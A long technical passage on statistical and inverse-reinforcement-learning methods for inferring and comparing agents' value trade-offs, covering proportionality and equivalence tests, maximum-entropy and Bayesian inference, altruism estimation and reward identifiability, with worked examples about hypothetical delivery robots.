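In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test that separates a difference in weights from a difference in consistency. If two agents have the same trade-off ratios, then one agent's coefficients are all the same positive multiple of the other's. The tester checks for this in three steps:

1. Fit a separate model to each agent and add the two log-likelihoods.
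2. Fit one model to both agents' choices, with a single set of weights and a free multiplier that lets one agent be noisier than the other.
3. Double the drop in log-likelihood from step 1 to step 2 and compare it with a chi-square distribution.

If each agent has k weights and there are no intercepts, the two separate models have 2k coefficients in total. The joint model has k weights and one multiplier, so the test has 2k − (k + 1) = k − 1 degrees of freedom, one for each independent trade-off ratio. With only one weight there is nothing to test, because any two positive numbers are proportional.

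Hensher and colleagues say that constants like the commuter's liking for cars don't belong in this comparison, because they reflect the average effect of whatever the tester left out. A tester can give each agent its own constant in both steps, and the degrees of freedom remain k − 1.

Suppose A and its noisier twin each get 200 offers of the five-minute shortcut and 200 of the three-minute one. A takes the five-minute shortcut 146 times and the three-minute one 54 times, while the twin takes them 124 and 76 times. Both records give a ratio of exactly 4, so the joint model fits as well as the separate ones and the statistic is 0. Requiring identical raw coefficients instead would give a statistic of 11.1, above the 5% cutoff of 6.0 for two degrees of freedom, and a tester would wrongly conclude that the two robots weigh minutes and damage differently.

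Hensher and colleagues describe an application by Taka Morikawa to travellers choosing between rail and car in the Netherlands. One set of data recorded trips that people had really made, and the other recorded how strongly they said they preferred one option over the other. The coefficients from the two sets were proportional, within the margin of error, but those from the stated preferences were only 0.27 times as large. People's answers to a survey were therefore much noisier than their real journeys. (Hensher and colleagues take the figure to mean about four times the error variance. By their own logistic formula, though, the multiplier is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so the standard deviation is about four times as large and the variance nearly 14 times.)

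In *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention*, researchers used the test to decide whether to combine data from South Africa and Zimbabwe. The statistic was 44.47, with a p-value below 0.01, so they rejected proportional weights and analysed the two countries separately. They also couldn't tell which country's respondents had chosen more consistently, because comparing β when weights aren't proportional requires an arbitrary decision about which weight to hold equal in both countries.

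A plot of one agent's coefficients against the other's is useful before running the test. If the weights are proportional, the points lie near a straight line through the origin whose slope is the ratio of the two agents' β. Hensher and colleagues stress that the plot is only a diagnostic aid, because it ignores sampling error.

Hensher and colleagues report that more than a dozen tests of proportional weights, on data from different places and collection methods, had produced few serious rejections. They also cite their own review of published studies, which found that many reported differences in preferences were most likely differences in noise. They conclude that researchers who claim a real difference should have to show that noise can't explain it. That is reasonable, but failing to reject proportional weights doesn't show that the preferences were the same, because the data can be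 too noisy or too few to reveal a difference.

### When a test finds no difference

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new robot, D, from the same production line as A, makes the same trade-offs as A. The tester gives both robots the twenty offers described above. A again takes seven of the five-minute shortcuts and three of the three-minute ones, while D takes five and two. The estimated ratios are 4.0 for A and 5.0 for D. The test statistic for proportional weights is about 1.1, below the cutoff of 3.8 for one degree of freedom, so the tester finds no significant difference.

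To see how little this means, the tester can work out a *confidence interval* for D's ratio divided by A's. The usual way to find the uncertainty of a trade-off ratio r is the *delta method*, which treats the ratio as roughly a straight-line function of the coefficients. If b₁ and b₂ are the coefficients on minutes and damage, then

Var(ln r) ≈ Var(b₁)/b₁² + Var(b₂)/b₂² − 2 Cov(b₁, b₂)/(b₁b₂)

where Var is variance and Cov is covariance, both of which the fitting software reports. The covariance matters a great deal. For A's twenty choices the standard error of ln r is 0.14, but leaving out the covariance would make it 0.83. If the two robots made their choices independently, the variances for A and D add up.

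D's ratio divided by A's is estimated at 1.25, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 1.97. That interval includes both 1, which would mean that the robots make identical trade-offs, and 1.75, the gap between A and B. The test failed to find a difference only because it had little chance of detecting one.

Even this interval is too narrow. The delta method works badly when the coefficient in the denominator might be close to zero, as the coefficient on minutes might be for both robots. Edgar Fieller's more careful method gives no finite upper limit for either robot's ratio. With more data, the two methods give similar answers.

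Researchers also use the delta method with real people. *Discrete choice experiment to investigate preferences for psychological intervention in cardiac rehabilitation* fitted a separate model to each group of respondents, divided the coefficients by the one for cost to Britain's National Health Service, and used the delta method to calculate intervals for the resulting trade-offs. Dividing by cost is convenient if respondents clearly care about it, but if they hardly do, every ratio in the study becomes uncertain.

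### Testing for equivalence

A tester who wants evidence of agreement has to treat the robots as different until the data show otherwise. No finite amount of noisy data can prove that two ratios are exactly equal, so the tester needs an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that still counts as agreement. With a margin of 20%, the robots agree if D's ratio divided by A's lies between 1/1.2 (about 0.83) and 1.2. The lower limit is 1/1.2 rather than 0.8 so that the result is the same if A's ratio is divided by D's instead.

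The tester then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that D's ratio is at most 0.83 times A's and one that it is at least 1.2 times A's. If the tester can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the robots agree to within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% at one end. Donald Schuirmann set out this procedure in 1987 for comparing drug formulations, and drug regulators commonly require the 90% interval for the ratio of a generic drug's absorption to the original's to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

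The twenty-offer test comes nowhere near passing, so the tester repeats it with 400 offers to each robot.

| | Short test | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| Offers of each shortcut, per robot | 10 | 200 |
| A takes (five-minute, three-minute) | 7, 3 | 140, 60 |
| D takes (five-minute, three-minute) | 5, 2 | 133, 53 |
| A's trade-off ratio | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| D's trade-off ratio | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| D's ratio divided by A's | 1.25 | 1.05 |
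| 90% interval | 0.85 to 1.83 | 0.97 to 1.13 |
| Within 20%? | Not shown | Yes |
| Within 10%? | Not shown | Not shown |

The long test shows that the robots agree to within 20%, but leaves open whether they agree to within 10%, because the interval extends past 1.1. A Bayesian who started with no strong opinion about the ratios would put the probability that they are within 10% of each other at about 86%.

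Choices can also show that two robots fall outside the margin. If B took 30% of six-minute shortcuts and 70% of eight-minute ones, 200 choices from each robot would give an estimate of B's ratio as 1.75 times A's, with a 90% interval from 1.61 to 1.91. This is enough to conclude that they differ by more than 20%.

With a very large number of choices, a difference of 2% would be statistically significant, and the test for proportional weights would reject equality. The same data could show that the robots' weights agree to within 20%. Both results can be correct, because a difference can be real and still too small to matter.

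The tester should choose the margin before seeing the data, according to how much a difference would matter in practice. If robots with ratios of 4.2 and 4.8 would do equally good work, a 20% margin is fine, since 4.8 is only 14% more than 4.2. A tighter margin requires more choices. If two robots are identical and each accepts one offer 70% of the time and the other 30%, a tester needs about 215 choices from each robot to have an 80% chance of showing agreement to within 20%, and about 780 to show agreement to within 10%. Offers near an agent's indifference point usually give more information about its ratio than lopsided ones, so a poor choice of offers would increase the number of choices needed.

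With more than two features, the tester has to check every pair. Suppose the robots also make noise. D's trade-off between minutes and damage might be 1.2 times A's, while its trade-off between minutes and noise is 1/1.2 times A's. Both are just inside the margin, but the two robots' trade-offs between damage and noise differ by a factor of 1.44.

### Order effects and repeated questions

These calculations assume that only the features affect an agent's choices and that each choice is independent of the others, but either assumption could be false.

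Many agents favour an option because of where it appears in a list. Suppose A has β = 1 and a bias that adds 1 to the log odds of whichever option comes first. If the shortcut always comes first and always does one unit of damage, the bias cancels part of the weight on damage. A's coefficients then appear to be (1, −3), so its ratio looks like 3 instead of 4.

Listing the shortcut first in half of the offers brings the indifference point back to 4, because the bias then raises the chance of choosing the shortcut as often as it lowers it. But a tester who ignores the order will mistake the bias for noise, since A now takes the five-minute shortcut 69% of the time instead of 73%. It is better to both vary the order and include it in the model. *Comparing internet and face-to-face surveys as methods for eliciting preferences* does something similar for a survey about social care in England,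 including each attribute's position in the model along with its level.

Agents can also change during a long test, as people do when they get tired or bored. *Not bored yet*, by Hess, Hensher and Daly, revisits this concern for surveys in which each respondent makes choices in many scenarios. A tester can check for such changes by applying the same test for proportional weights to a single agent's early and late choices. If only β has changed, the ratios are still usable. If the ratios have changed, a difference between two agents might only reflect how far each had got through the questions.

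If a robot remembers its last answer and repeats it, asking the same question ten times gives no more information than asking once, but the formulas count the replies as ten independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the 400 choices from each robot in the long test contained only as much information as 100 independent ones. The true standard errors would then be twice as large, and the 90% interval would run from 0.91 to 1.21, which no longer fits inside the 20% margin. The tester would have declared agreement too soon. The tester can reduce this problem by varying the offers. Where repetition is unavoidable, the tester can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related answers rather than single ones.

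At the other extreme, an agent's choices may have no noise. If a robot takes every shortcut that saves at least 5 minutes per unit of damage and refuses every one that saves 3 or less, maximum likelihood has no finite solution, because a larger β, which means less noise, always improves the fit. Software may report very large coefficients and standard errors. The choices still show that the robot's weight on a unit of damage is between 3 and 5 times its weight on a minute.

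## Inferring weights from sequences of actions

When a robot takes a shortcut, the outcome is immediate. A longer delivery involves a series of choices, and the robot may take an action only because of what it leads to. Suppose robot A leaves the depot by a slow lane, losing 3 minutes, because the lane leads to a track that saves 10 minutes. A tester who looked only at the turn into the lane would conclude that A prefers to lose time.

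From the depot, the robot can take either the main road, which saves no time and does no damage, or the lane, which adds 3 minutes and leads to a yard. From the yard, it can take either a rough track, which saves 10 minutes and does one unit of damage, or a paved track, which saves 2 minutes and does no damage.

### Adding up features over time

To score an action, the tester adds up the features that follow from it, counting later ones less. If a feature counts γ times as much for each step of delay, the *feature expectations* of taking action a in state s are

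Φ(s, a) = E[f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …]

Here f₀ lists the features of the action itself, f₁ those of the next step, and so on, with the agent following its policy after the first action. E means the average over chance events. The reward at each step is w · f, and the weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum:

value of the action = E[w · f₀ + γ w · f₁ + γ² w · f₂ + …] = w · Φ(s, a)

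Abbeel and Ng use the same step to score whole policies. With γ = 0.9, the results for the three routes from the depot are as follows.

| Route | Φ (minutes, damage) | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Lane, then rough track | (6, 0.9) | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| Lane, then paved track | (−1.2, 0) | −1.2 | −1.2 |

A takes the lane and B takes the main road. Each choice gives the same kind of inequality as before, with Φ in place of the features:

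w · (Φ of chosen action − Φ of rejected action) ≥ 0

A turned into the lane and then took the rough track, which implies that A would give up at most 6/0.9, or 6.67, minutes to avoid one unit of damage. B took the main road, which implies that B would give up at least 6.67 minutes.

The accuracy of these inequalities depends on the tester's model of the environment. If the tester wrongly assumed that the robots don't discount, the cutoff would be 7 instead of 6.67, and B would seem exactly indifferent. Arora and Doshi (2018) survey methods for testers with an incomplete model of the environment or an incomplete view of the agent.

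### The consistent reward set

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Together these make up the policy's *consistent reward set*. In the simplest case the reward depends only on the state. Label the actions so that the policy takes a₁ in every state, let P(a) be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and let R list the rewards. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

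(P(a₁) − P(a)) (I − γP(a₁))⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The term (I − γP(a₁))⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, gives the value of each state to an agent that follows the policy. The first bracket compares the average value of the next state under the policy's action with the average under another action. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition from Bellman's principle that the best action has the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted later value. The immediate reward drops out because it is the same for every action.

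If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the condition for optimality becomes one inequality on the weights w for each state and each rejected action. The tester only needs to check single departures from the policy, because a policy that no single change can improve is optimal.

In the yard, both robots would take the rough track, since A scores it at 6 and B at 3, against 2 for the paved track. Both ratios are therefore at most 8. Assuming that saving time is good and damage is bad, A's choices are consistent with ratios from 0 to 6.67, and B's with ratios from 6.67 to 8. The only ratio in both ranges is 6.67, so the robots have different weights unless both are exactly indifferent at the depot. A tester who watched only B's deliveries would never see it in the yard, and could conclude only that B's ratio is at least 6.67.

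If two consistent sets don't overlap, the agents weigh their values differently. But even a complete overlap is weak evidence that they agree. In this example, robots with ratios of 1 and 6 have the same consistent set. Every consistent set also contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because that reward makes every policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward function. Brown and colleagues build short alignment tests from the aligned reward polytope, which is closely related to the consistent set.

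Ng and Russell therefore proposed choosing the reward function in the set that maximizes the gap in value between the policy's action and the next best one, summed over all states. Their method limits the size of the rewards and can add a penalty for large ones. Linear programming can find the solution.

The rule measures weights poorly. If each weight must lie between −1 and 1 and there is no penalty, A gets weights of (1, 1), as though it enjoyed damage, because a taste for damage would make the rough track an even clearer choice. If the tester insists that damage can't be good, A gets (1, 0), a ratio of 0, as though it didn't care about damage at all. B gets (0.15, −1), a ratio of 6.67. Two nearly identical robots, with true ratios of 6.5 and 6.8, would also get 0 and 6.67. A tester comparing agents should compare the sets instead.

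Ng and Russell's method takes a policy and a model of the environment as inputs, and assumes that the agent never makes a mistake. They also gave an algorithm for the more realistic case in which the tester sees only a finite number of trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

### Maximum-entropy inference

In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues allowed for mistakes with *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning. If actions have certain outcomes, the method gives each route the probability

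P(route) = exp(w · Φ(route)) / (sum of exp(w · Φ) over all routes)

This is the logit model with whole routes as the options and β absorbed into w. The name comes from another derivation of the formula. Many sets of route probabilities would reproduce the average features in the agent's record. This one has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads the probability as evenly as those averages allow.

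The inputs are observed trajectories and a model of the environment, and the output is a single weight vector. To find it, the tester maximises the likelihood of the observed routes. The slope of the log-likelihood has a simple form:

slope = observed average of Φ − average of Φ that the model predicts

The slope is zero at the best fit, so the fitted model collects the same average features as the agent did.

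Suppose A makes 200 deliveries: 179 by the rough track, 16 by the main road and 5 by the paved track. A averages 5.34 minutes and 0.81 units of damage per trip. If the tester starts from B's weights, the model predicts 2.0 minutes and 0.33 units of damage. Both are too low, so the tester raises both weights, which makes the weight on damage less negative. The process ends with weights of 0.97 on minutes and −3.78 on damage, a ratio of 3.9, close to the true value of 4.

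That accuracy is partly luck. If A had taken the paved track instead of the rough track on three of the trips, the estimate would have been 2.1. The split between the main road and the paved track is the only evidence of how much A minds losing time by itself, and it comes from 21 of the 200 trips. Routes that an agent rarely takes can therefore affect the estimate greatly.

Chance outcomes cause a different problem. The original method multiplied the formula by the probabilities of the chance events, as if the agent could partly choose its luck. Suppose a track is equally likely to save or lose 4 minutes. On average it is no better than the main road, but the formula predicts that a robot with a weight of 1 on minutes will choose it 96% of the time. *Maximum causal entropy* corrects this by making each action depend only on what the agent knows when it acts, and predicts that the robot will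 choose the track 50% of the time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described this version as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

### Bayesian inference

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced a Bayesian version in 2007. It needs the same inputs as maximum-entropy inference, plus a behavioural model and a prior probability for each weight vector. It returns a posterior over all weight vectors, which allows a direct comparison of two agents.

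Suppose the tester knows that each robot's weight on a minute is 1 and that β = 1. The tester thinks that ratios of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 are equally likely, then watches ten deliveries by each of A, B and D (the new robot from A's production line). A takes the rough track nine times, B four times and D eight times. Using the route probabilities above as the likelihood gives these posteriors, to the nearest percentage point.

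| Ratio | Chance of taking the rough track | Posterior for A | Posterior for D | Posterior for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 32% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 89% | 41% | 30% | 0% |
| 5 | 77% | 24% | 44% | 2% |
| 6 | 58% | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 7 | 36% | 0% | 1% | 53% |
| 8 | 19% | 0% | 0% | 16% |

If the equivalence margin is one minute per unit of damage, the tester multiplies the two robots' posteriors for every pair of ratios no more than 1 apart, then adds up the results to get the probability that the robots agree to within the margin. Before any deliveries, this probability was 44% for either pair. After ten trips, it is 70% for A and D and 11% for A and B. The trips are good evidence that B differs from A by more than the margin, but they leave real doubt about whether D agrees with A.

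These figures assume that β is known. A robot with A's ratio but a β of 0.1 would also take the rough track about 40% of the time, because it chooses almost at random. With enough trips, the tester could still tell this robot from B, because it would take the paved track 28% of the time and B only 15%. If β is unknown, the tester should put a prior on β too and average over it.

### Recovering weights on named values

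The features can also be moral values. In *value-system learning*, a *grounding* measures how well each action serves each value, and an agent's value system is the set of weights it gives those values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried to recover both the grounding and the weights in two simulated environments.

In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses among five actions, such as containing the fire or evacuating people. The values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible whatever the conditions. To learn the grounding, the researchers used 10,000 comparisons between pairs of trajectories, each scored by how much better one trajectory served a value. They preferred comparisons because optimal behaviour shows which action is best but not how the others rank.

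They then used maximum-entropy inference to find the weights of six simulated firefighters, who ranged from caring only about proximity to caring only about professionalism. The algorithm adjusted the weights until the predicted frequency of each action in each state matched the agent's. The recovered weights were right to three decimal places with the true grounding and off by at most 0.002 with the learned one.

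The conditions were nearly ideal. The firefighters' choices were noisy in exactly the way the algorithm assumed, and the researchers calculated the frequencies from the agents' actual policies instead of estimating them from observed actions, which a tester can't do with a real agent. Abbeel and Ng give a number of trajectories that is always enough for their own algorithm. With two features and γ = 0.9, about 175,000 trajectories are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a policy that scores within 0.1 of the expert's on totals that can reach 10. This is a worst-case figure, but it shows that the sampling error Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoided can be substantial.

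The results were less reassuring in the second environment, Roadworld, where drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network (714 road segments) and weigh sustainability (fuel), comfort and efficiency (time). The learned policies matched the drivers' routes except in ties between equally good routes, but some of the estimated weights were well off. For a driver with weights of (0, 0.33, 0.67) for sustainability, comfort and efficiency, the estimate was (0.148, 0.405, 0.447). The driver cared twice as much about efficiency as about comfort and not at all about sustainability, but the estimate gives comfort and efficiency nearly equal weight.

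Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads save both fuel and time, so more weight on either can make up for less weight on the other.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Average sustainability | Average comfort | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | −6.80 | −8.99 | −4.82 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | −6.80 | −8.99 | −4.82 |

One of these drivers ignores sustainability and the other gives it a third of the total weight, but their trips score the same on all three values to two decimal places. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reported that maximum likelihood quickly identified the unknown reward function from near-optimal behaviour, assuming a reward linear in known features. Roadworld meets that assumption, but to identify the weights, the roads must also offer choices between routes where the features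 vary separately.

A tester can compare the rankings that two agents' weights produce instead of the weights themselves. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the *discordance* between two agents as the share of trajectory pairs that they rank differently. They use it to sort a society into clusters, each with its own weights, aiming for low discordance between an agent and its cluster and high discordance between clusters. One advantage of this measure is that it treats weight vectors with the same practical effect as the same. The misjudged driver's recovered weights, for instance, correctly predicted its preferences for 95% of randomly chosen pairs of trajectories. But discordance depends on which pairs are compared. If fuel and time favour different trajectories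 in only a few pairs, a driver who ignores sustainability will show little discordance with one who cares about it.

### How much agents weigh each other's rewards

An agent may also care about what happens to other agents, and this too is a trade-off that a tester can try to measure. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model each agent's total reward as

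own reward + λ × (average of the other agents' own rewards)

where λ is the agent's altruism. At λ = 0 the agent is selfish, at 1 it counts the others' average reward as much as its own, and at −1 it is as keen to harm them as to benefit itself. The model assumes that the agents know each other's rewards, and that an agent's λ is the same whoever it is with.

An observer who watches only one group usually can't separate λ from the agent's other tastes. For example, two robots meet at a narrow gate, and one of them, A, lets its partner through first. A loses c points by waiting, and its partner gains 6. If we infer from A's choices that waiting is worth 1 point to it overall, then 6λ − c = 1, where λ is the weight A gives to its partner's points. A might care about its partner, with λ = 0.5 and c = 2, or it might be selfish and enjoy resting, with λ = 0 and c = −1.

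Pairing A with a less hurried partner, who gains only 2 points when A waits, makes it possible to find both λ and c. If waiting is now worth −1 to A, then 2λ − c = −1. Subtracting this from the first equation, 6λ − c = 1, gives λ = 0.5, and then c = 2. A second partner who also gained 6 points would only have given the first equation again.

In practice the tester doesn't know what the partners gain either, and has to infer it from their behaviour, which may depend on their own altruism. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that unlimited data determine λ exactly, and the agents' own rewards up to a constant, if the tester observes every agent in two different groups and the change of group makes enough difference to where each agent's actions lead. For a game with n players, n + 1 agents are enough to form the groups. The proof assumes that β is known and that the agents are at equilibrium, with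 each responding to the others as well as its level of noise allows.

They tested the idea with two Bayesian methods. The direct method assumes the agents are at equilibrium. The other first infers the agents' policies and then favours rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal. The main tests used random three-player games with 512 states and four available agents. Every method received 200 trajectories in total, whether from one group or from all four. The table gives the error in λ, scaled so that random guessing would produce an error of 1.

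| Method | One group | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Policies first (best version) | 0.352 | 0.024 |
| Direct | 0.059 | 0.040 |

Having several groups greatly helped the policies-first method, but the direct method did nearly as well with one group as with several. The direct method assumes that agents are at equilibrium, which was true of these simulated agents. It was less robust in four-player games.

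In a second experiment, based on the cooking game *Overcooked*, three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs. The policies-first method's error in λ was 0.076 with trajectories from only one pair, and 0.008 with the same number of trajectories spread across all three pairs. The researchers then replaced one chef with an artificial partner that used the inferred rewards and a λ they chose. When those rewards came from MAMQL, an existing method trained on one pair, raising the partner's intended altruism didn't help the remaining chef and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was wrong about what that chef wanted.

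All of these agents were simulated with the same β. The shared β matters for comparing altruism, because λ depends on how large one agent's rewards are relative to another's, and the tester judges their size by how consistently each agent pursues them. If A has λ = 0.5 and β = 1, but its selfish partner has β = 0.5, a tester who assumes β = 1 for both will think the partner's rewards are half their real size. The tester will then estimate A's λ as 1 to explain how often A gives way.

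## What behaviour leaves undetermined

Suppose a tester knows the environment, the discount factor γ and the agent's β, and has watched the agent long enough to know its policy exactly. A reward function is *identifiable* if data like these determine it uniquely, apart from changes that could never affect behaviour. Data from a single environment usually don't determine it uniquely, so two agents can behave identically there, down to the frequency of their mistakes, and still want very different things.

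This doesn't matter to a tester who only wants to predict what the agent will do in the same circumstances. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so a model that merely fits past behaviour can fail after a change of policy. To predict what an agent will do in new circumstances, a tester generally needs the agent's actual reward function, not just one that fits its past behaviour.

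### Differences that no test can reveal

A reward function that is zero everywhere fits anything a noise-free agent does, in any environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) argue that a tester shouldn't expect to rule it out. An agent that cares about nothing can behave exactly like one that cares about something, so a method that always recognised indifferent agents would misjudge some of the others. Amin and Singh therefore ask a method to find the right answer only when the agent isn't indifferent.

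Adding the same constant to every state's reward, like rescaling, leaves a noise-free agent's behaviour unchanged in every environment. Amin and Singh call these ambiguities *representational* because they concern only how one writes the reward function down. For four states, they treat rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as the same. They call an ambiguity *experimental* if the observed behaviour fits two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in some other environment.

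Noise in an agent's choices helps a tester infer its rewards. A noisy agent with zero reward picks every action equally often, so any steady preference rules out zero reward. A tester who knows the noise parameter β can also work out the scale of the rewards.

### Potential shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious way to change rewards without changing the best policy, called *potential shaping*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add

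γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to the next state s′. Over a journey these terms cancel. The first move adds γ times the potential of the second state. The next move subtracts that state's potential, which counts γ times as much because it comes a step later. All that survives is −Φ of the starting state, and nothing the agent does can change that.

Suppose a robot can be in a depot or a yard, with a gate between them. At each step it either stays put or drives through the gate. Robot E gains 1 point for every step it begins in the yard. Robot F gains no points for being in either place, but it gains 9 points for driving into the yard and loses 9 for driving out.

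With γ = 0.9, F's rewards are E's plus potential shaping, with a potential of 0 for the depot and 10 for the yard. Driving in adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. Staying in the yard adds 9 − 10 = −1, which cancels E's 1 point. Driving out adds −10 to E's 1 point, so F gets −9.

If a robot enters the yard and stays for good, E collects 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 points over the following steps, while F collects 9 points at once. The two robots therefore have equally strong reasons to enter. If β = 1, both choose to be in the yard at the next step 71% of the time, wherever they are now, so a tester could not tell them apart by watching them for longer.

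### How much one environment leaves open

Cao and colleagues worked out every reward function that fits a noisily optimal agent. This agent follows the logit model, with the long-run value of each action in place of the score of an option, so

ln π(a|s) = β × (value of action a in state s − v(s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and v(s) is the value to the agent of being in s. (In this model v includes a bonus for varied choices, so it is higher than the rewards alone would make it.) The value of an action is its reward, R(s, a), plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Substituting this and rearranging gives

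R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and Σ adds up over all the possible next states. (Cao and colleagues write f for R and λ for 1/β.)

The tester knows everything on the right-hand side except v. Cao and colleagues prove in their first theorem that, for any v the tester chooses, the formula gives exactly one reward function that would produce the observed policy and make v the true values.

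With two states and two actions, there are four unknown rewards. The policy gives us only two facts, the log odds between the actions in each state, so two numbers remain free, v(depot) and v(yard). In general, n states and k actions give nk rewards and n(k − 1) facts, which leaves n free numbers. A robot on a grid of 100 squares with four actions has 400 rewards, and 100 numbers remain undetermined however long we watch it.

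The table shows three choices of v for the robot that picks the yard 71% of the time.

| v(depot), v(yard) | Stay in depot | Go to yard | Stay in yard | Go to depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.4, 13.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12.4, 12.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 12.4, 3.4 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 |

The first row is E and the last is F. The middle row is a robot that gains 0.9 points for every step that ends in the yard. Raising both values by the same amount would add a constant to all four rewards, so only the gap between them matters, but that gap can be any size in either direction.

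### Changing the environment

Suppose the gate jams, so that a robot that drives at it stays where it is. At the depot, E now gets nothing whatever it does, so it drives at the gate half the time. What F does depends on what its 9 points are for, which we couldn't infer from its old behaviour. If they are for passing through the gate, F is now indifferent too. If they are for setting off towards the yard, it will drive at the jammed gate almost every time. We'll call this second kind of robot G. While the gate worked, every robot that set off also passed through, so F and G had the same rewards.

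The tester could instead change how much the future counts. If the whole task has a 4 in 9 chance of ending at each step, the effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5. E then has much less reason to enter the yard, because its reward comes from time spent there later. F and G become keener to enter, because they get their reward immediately and now care less about the 9 points they would lose by leaving.

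| How often the robot tries to enter the yard from the depot | Working gate, γ = 0.9 | Jammed gate, γ = 0.9 | Working gate, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (time in the yard) | 71% | 50% | 62% |
| F (passing through the gate) | 71% | 50% | 99% |
| G (setting off for the yard) | 71% | 99.99% | 99% |

E and F still act alike when the gate jams because potential shaping on actual moves doesn't change behaviour in any layout of roads and gates, as long as the discount factor γ stays the same. Only changing γ will make them act differently. G acts differently from both when the gate jams because its reward depends on what it attempts.

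A deadline can also separate agents. On the last step before a task ends, only the immediate reward counts, so E would be indifferent about entering the yard and F would almost always enter. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues, show that a tester can use a deadline to identify the whole reward function up to a constant. The tester has to know what the agent gets for finishing in each state, the rewards must not change over time, and the agent's actions must give it enough different ways to spend its time. With the gate working, a two-step task starting from the depot would be enough.

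### When a second environment is enough

If an agent has the same reward function in two environments, the formula must give the same R in both. Setting the two expressions equal gives nk equations, one for each state and action, with 2n unknown values (n for each environment). Cao and colleagues show that if the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward function up to a constant. Changing the discount factor, the results of actions, or both can be enough.

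Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test that a computer can run for whether behaviour in two environments is enough to identify the reward function up to a constant. In each environment, each action a has a matrix Tₐ of the probabilities of moving from any state to any other or staying put. Placing the matrices I − γTₐ for the two environments side by side, where γ is the discount factor, and stacking these pairs for all the actions gives a matrix with 2n columns, where n is the number of states. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that at most 2n − 1 of its columns are linearly independent and some set of that size is.

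For the depot and the yard, the rank must be 3. The working gate and the jammed gate together give 3, and so do two discount factors with a working gate. Observing the same environment twice gives only 2. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random cases with 18 states and 5 actions, and all had the required rank of 35. Two versions of a 100-square grid in which the agent's moves went astray at different rates also had the required rank, as did a single version with two discount factors.

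Environments can satisfy the rank condition and still be too similar to be useful. If γ falls only from 0.9 to 0.89, the condition holds, but E now chooses the yard 70.9% of the time and F 72.9%. A tester would need about 7,800 choices from each robot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. At γ = 0.5, about 15 would be enough. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that the equations need to be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policy don't cause large errors in the rewards. The rank is also very sensitive to errors in the estimated transition probabilities, and Rolland and colleagues provide a stricter condition that allows for those errors.

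Sometimes no number of environments is enough to identify a reward function. Suppose a robot can't affect the weather or avoid getting wet when it rains. A robot that loses 5 points for every wet step will then act the same as one that doesn't mind rain. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such an *exogenous* variable, observing any number of agents with the same reward function is not enough to identify it. This holds even if the weather affects the roads and follows a different pattern in each environment. The difference between the two robots would affect their behaviour only if they could shelter from the rain.

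### A tester who can build environments

Amin and Singh show that a tester who can decide where every action leads can remove experimental ambiguity using a small number of environments. They assume that the agent makes no mistakes, that its reward depends only on the state, and that the tester sees its complete policy in each environment.

The tester first looks for the agent's favourite state. For any two states, the tester builds an environment where the agent starts in one and can stay there or move to the other. If it stays, it values that state at least as much as the other. One environment can hold many separate pairs, so each environment halves the number of candidates. The tester can find the least favourite state in the same way.

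In each of the other states, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. If the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0, the gamble is worth 1 − α. An agent that takes the gamble when α = 0.5 values its current state at no more than 0.5, so the tester next tries α = 0.75. Each environment halves the remaining range of possible values for every state at once.

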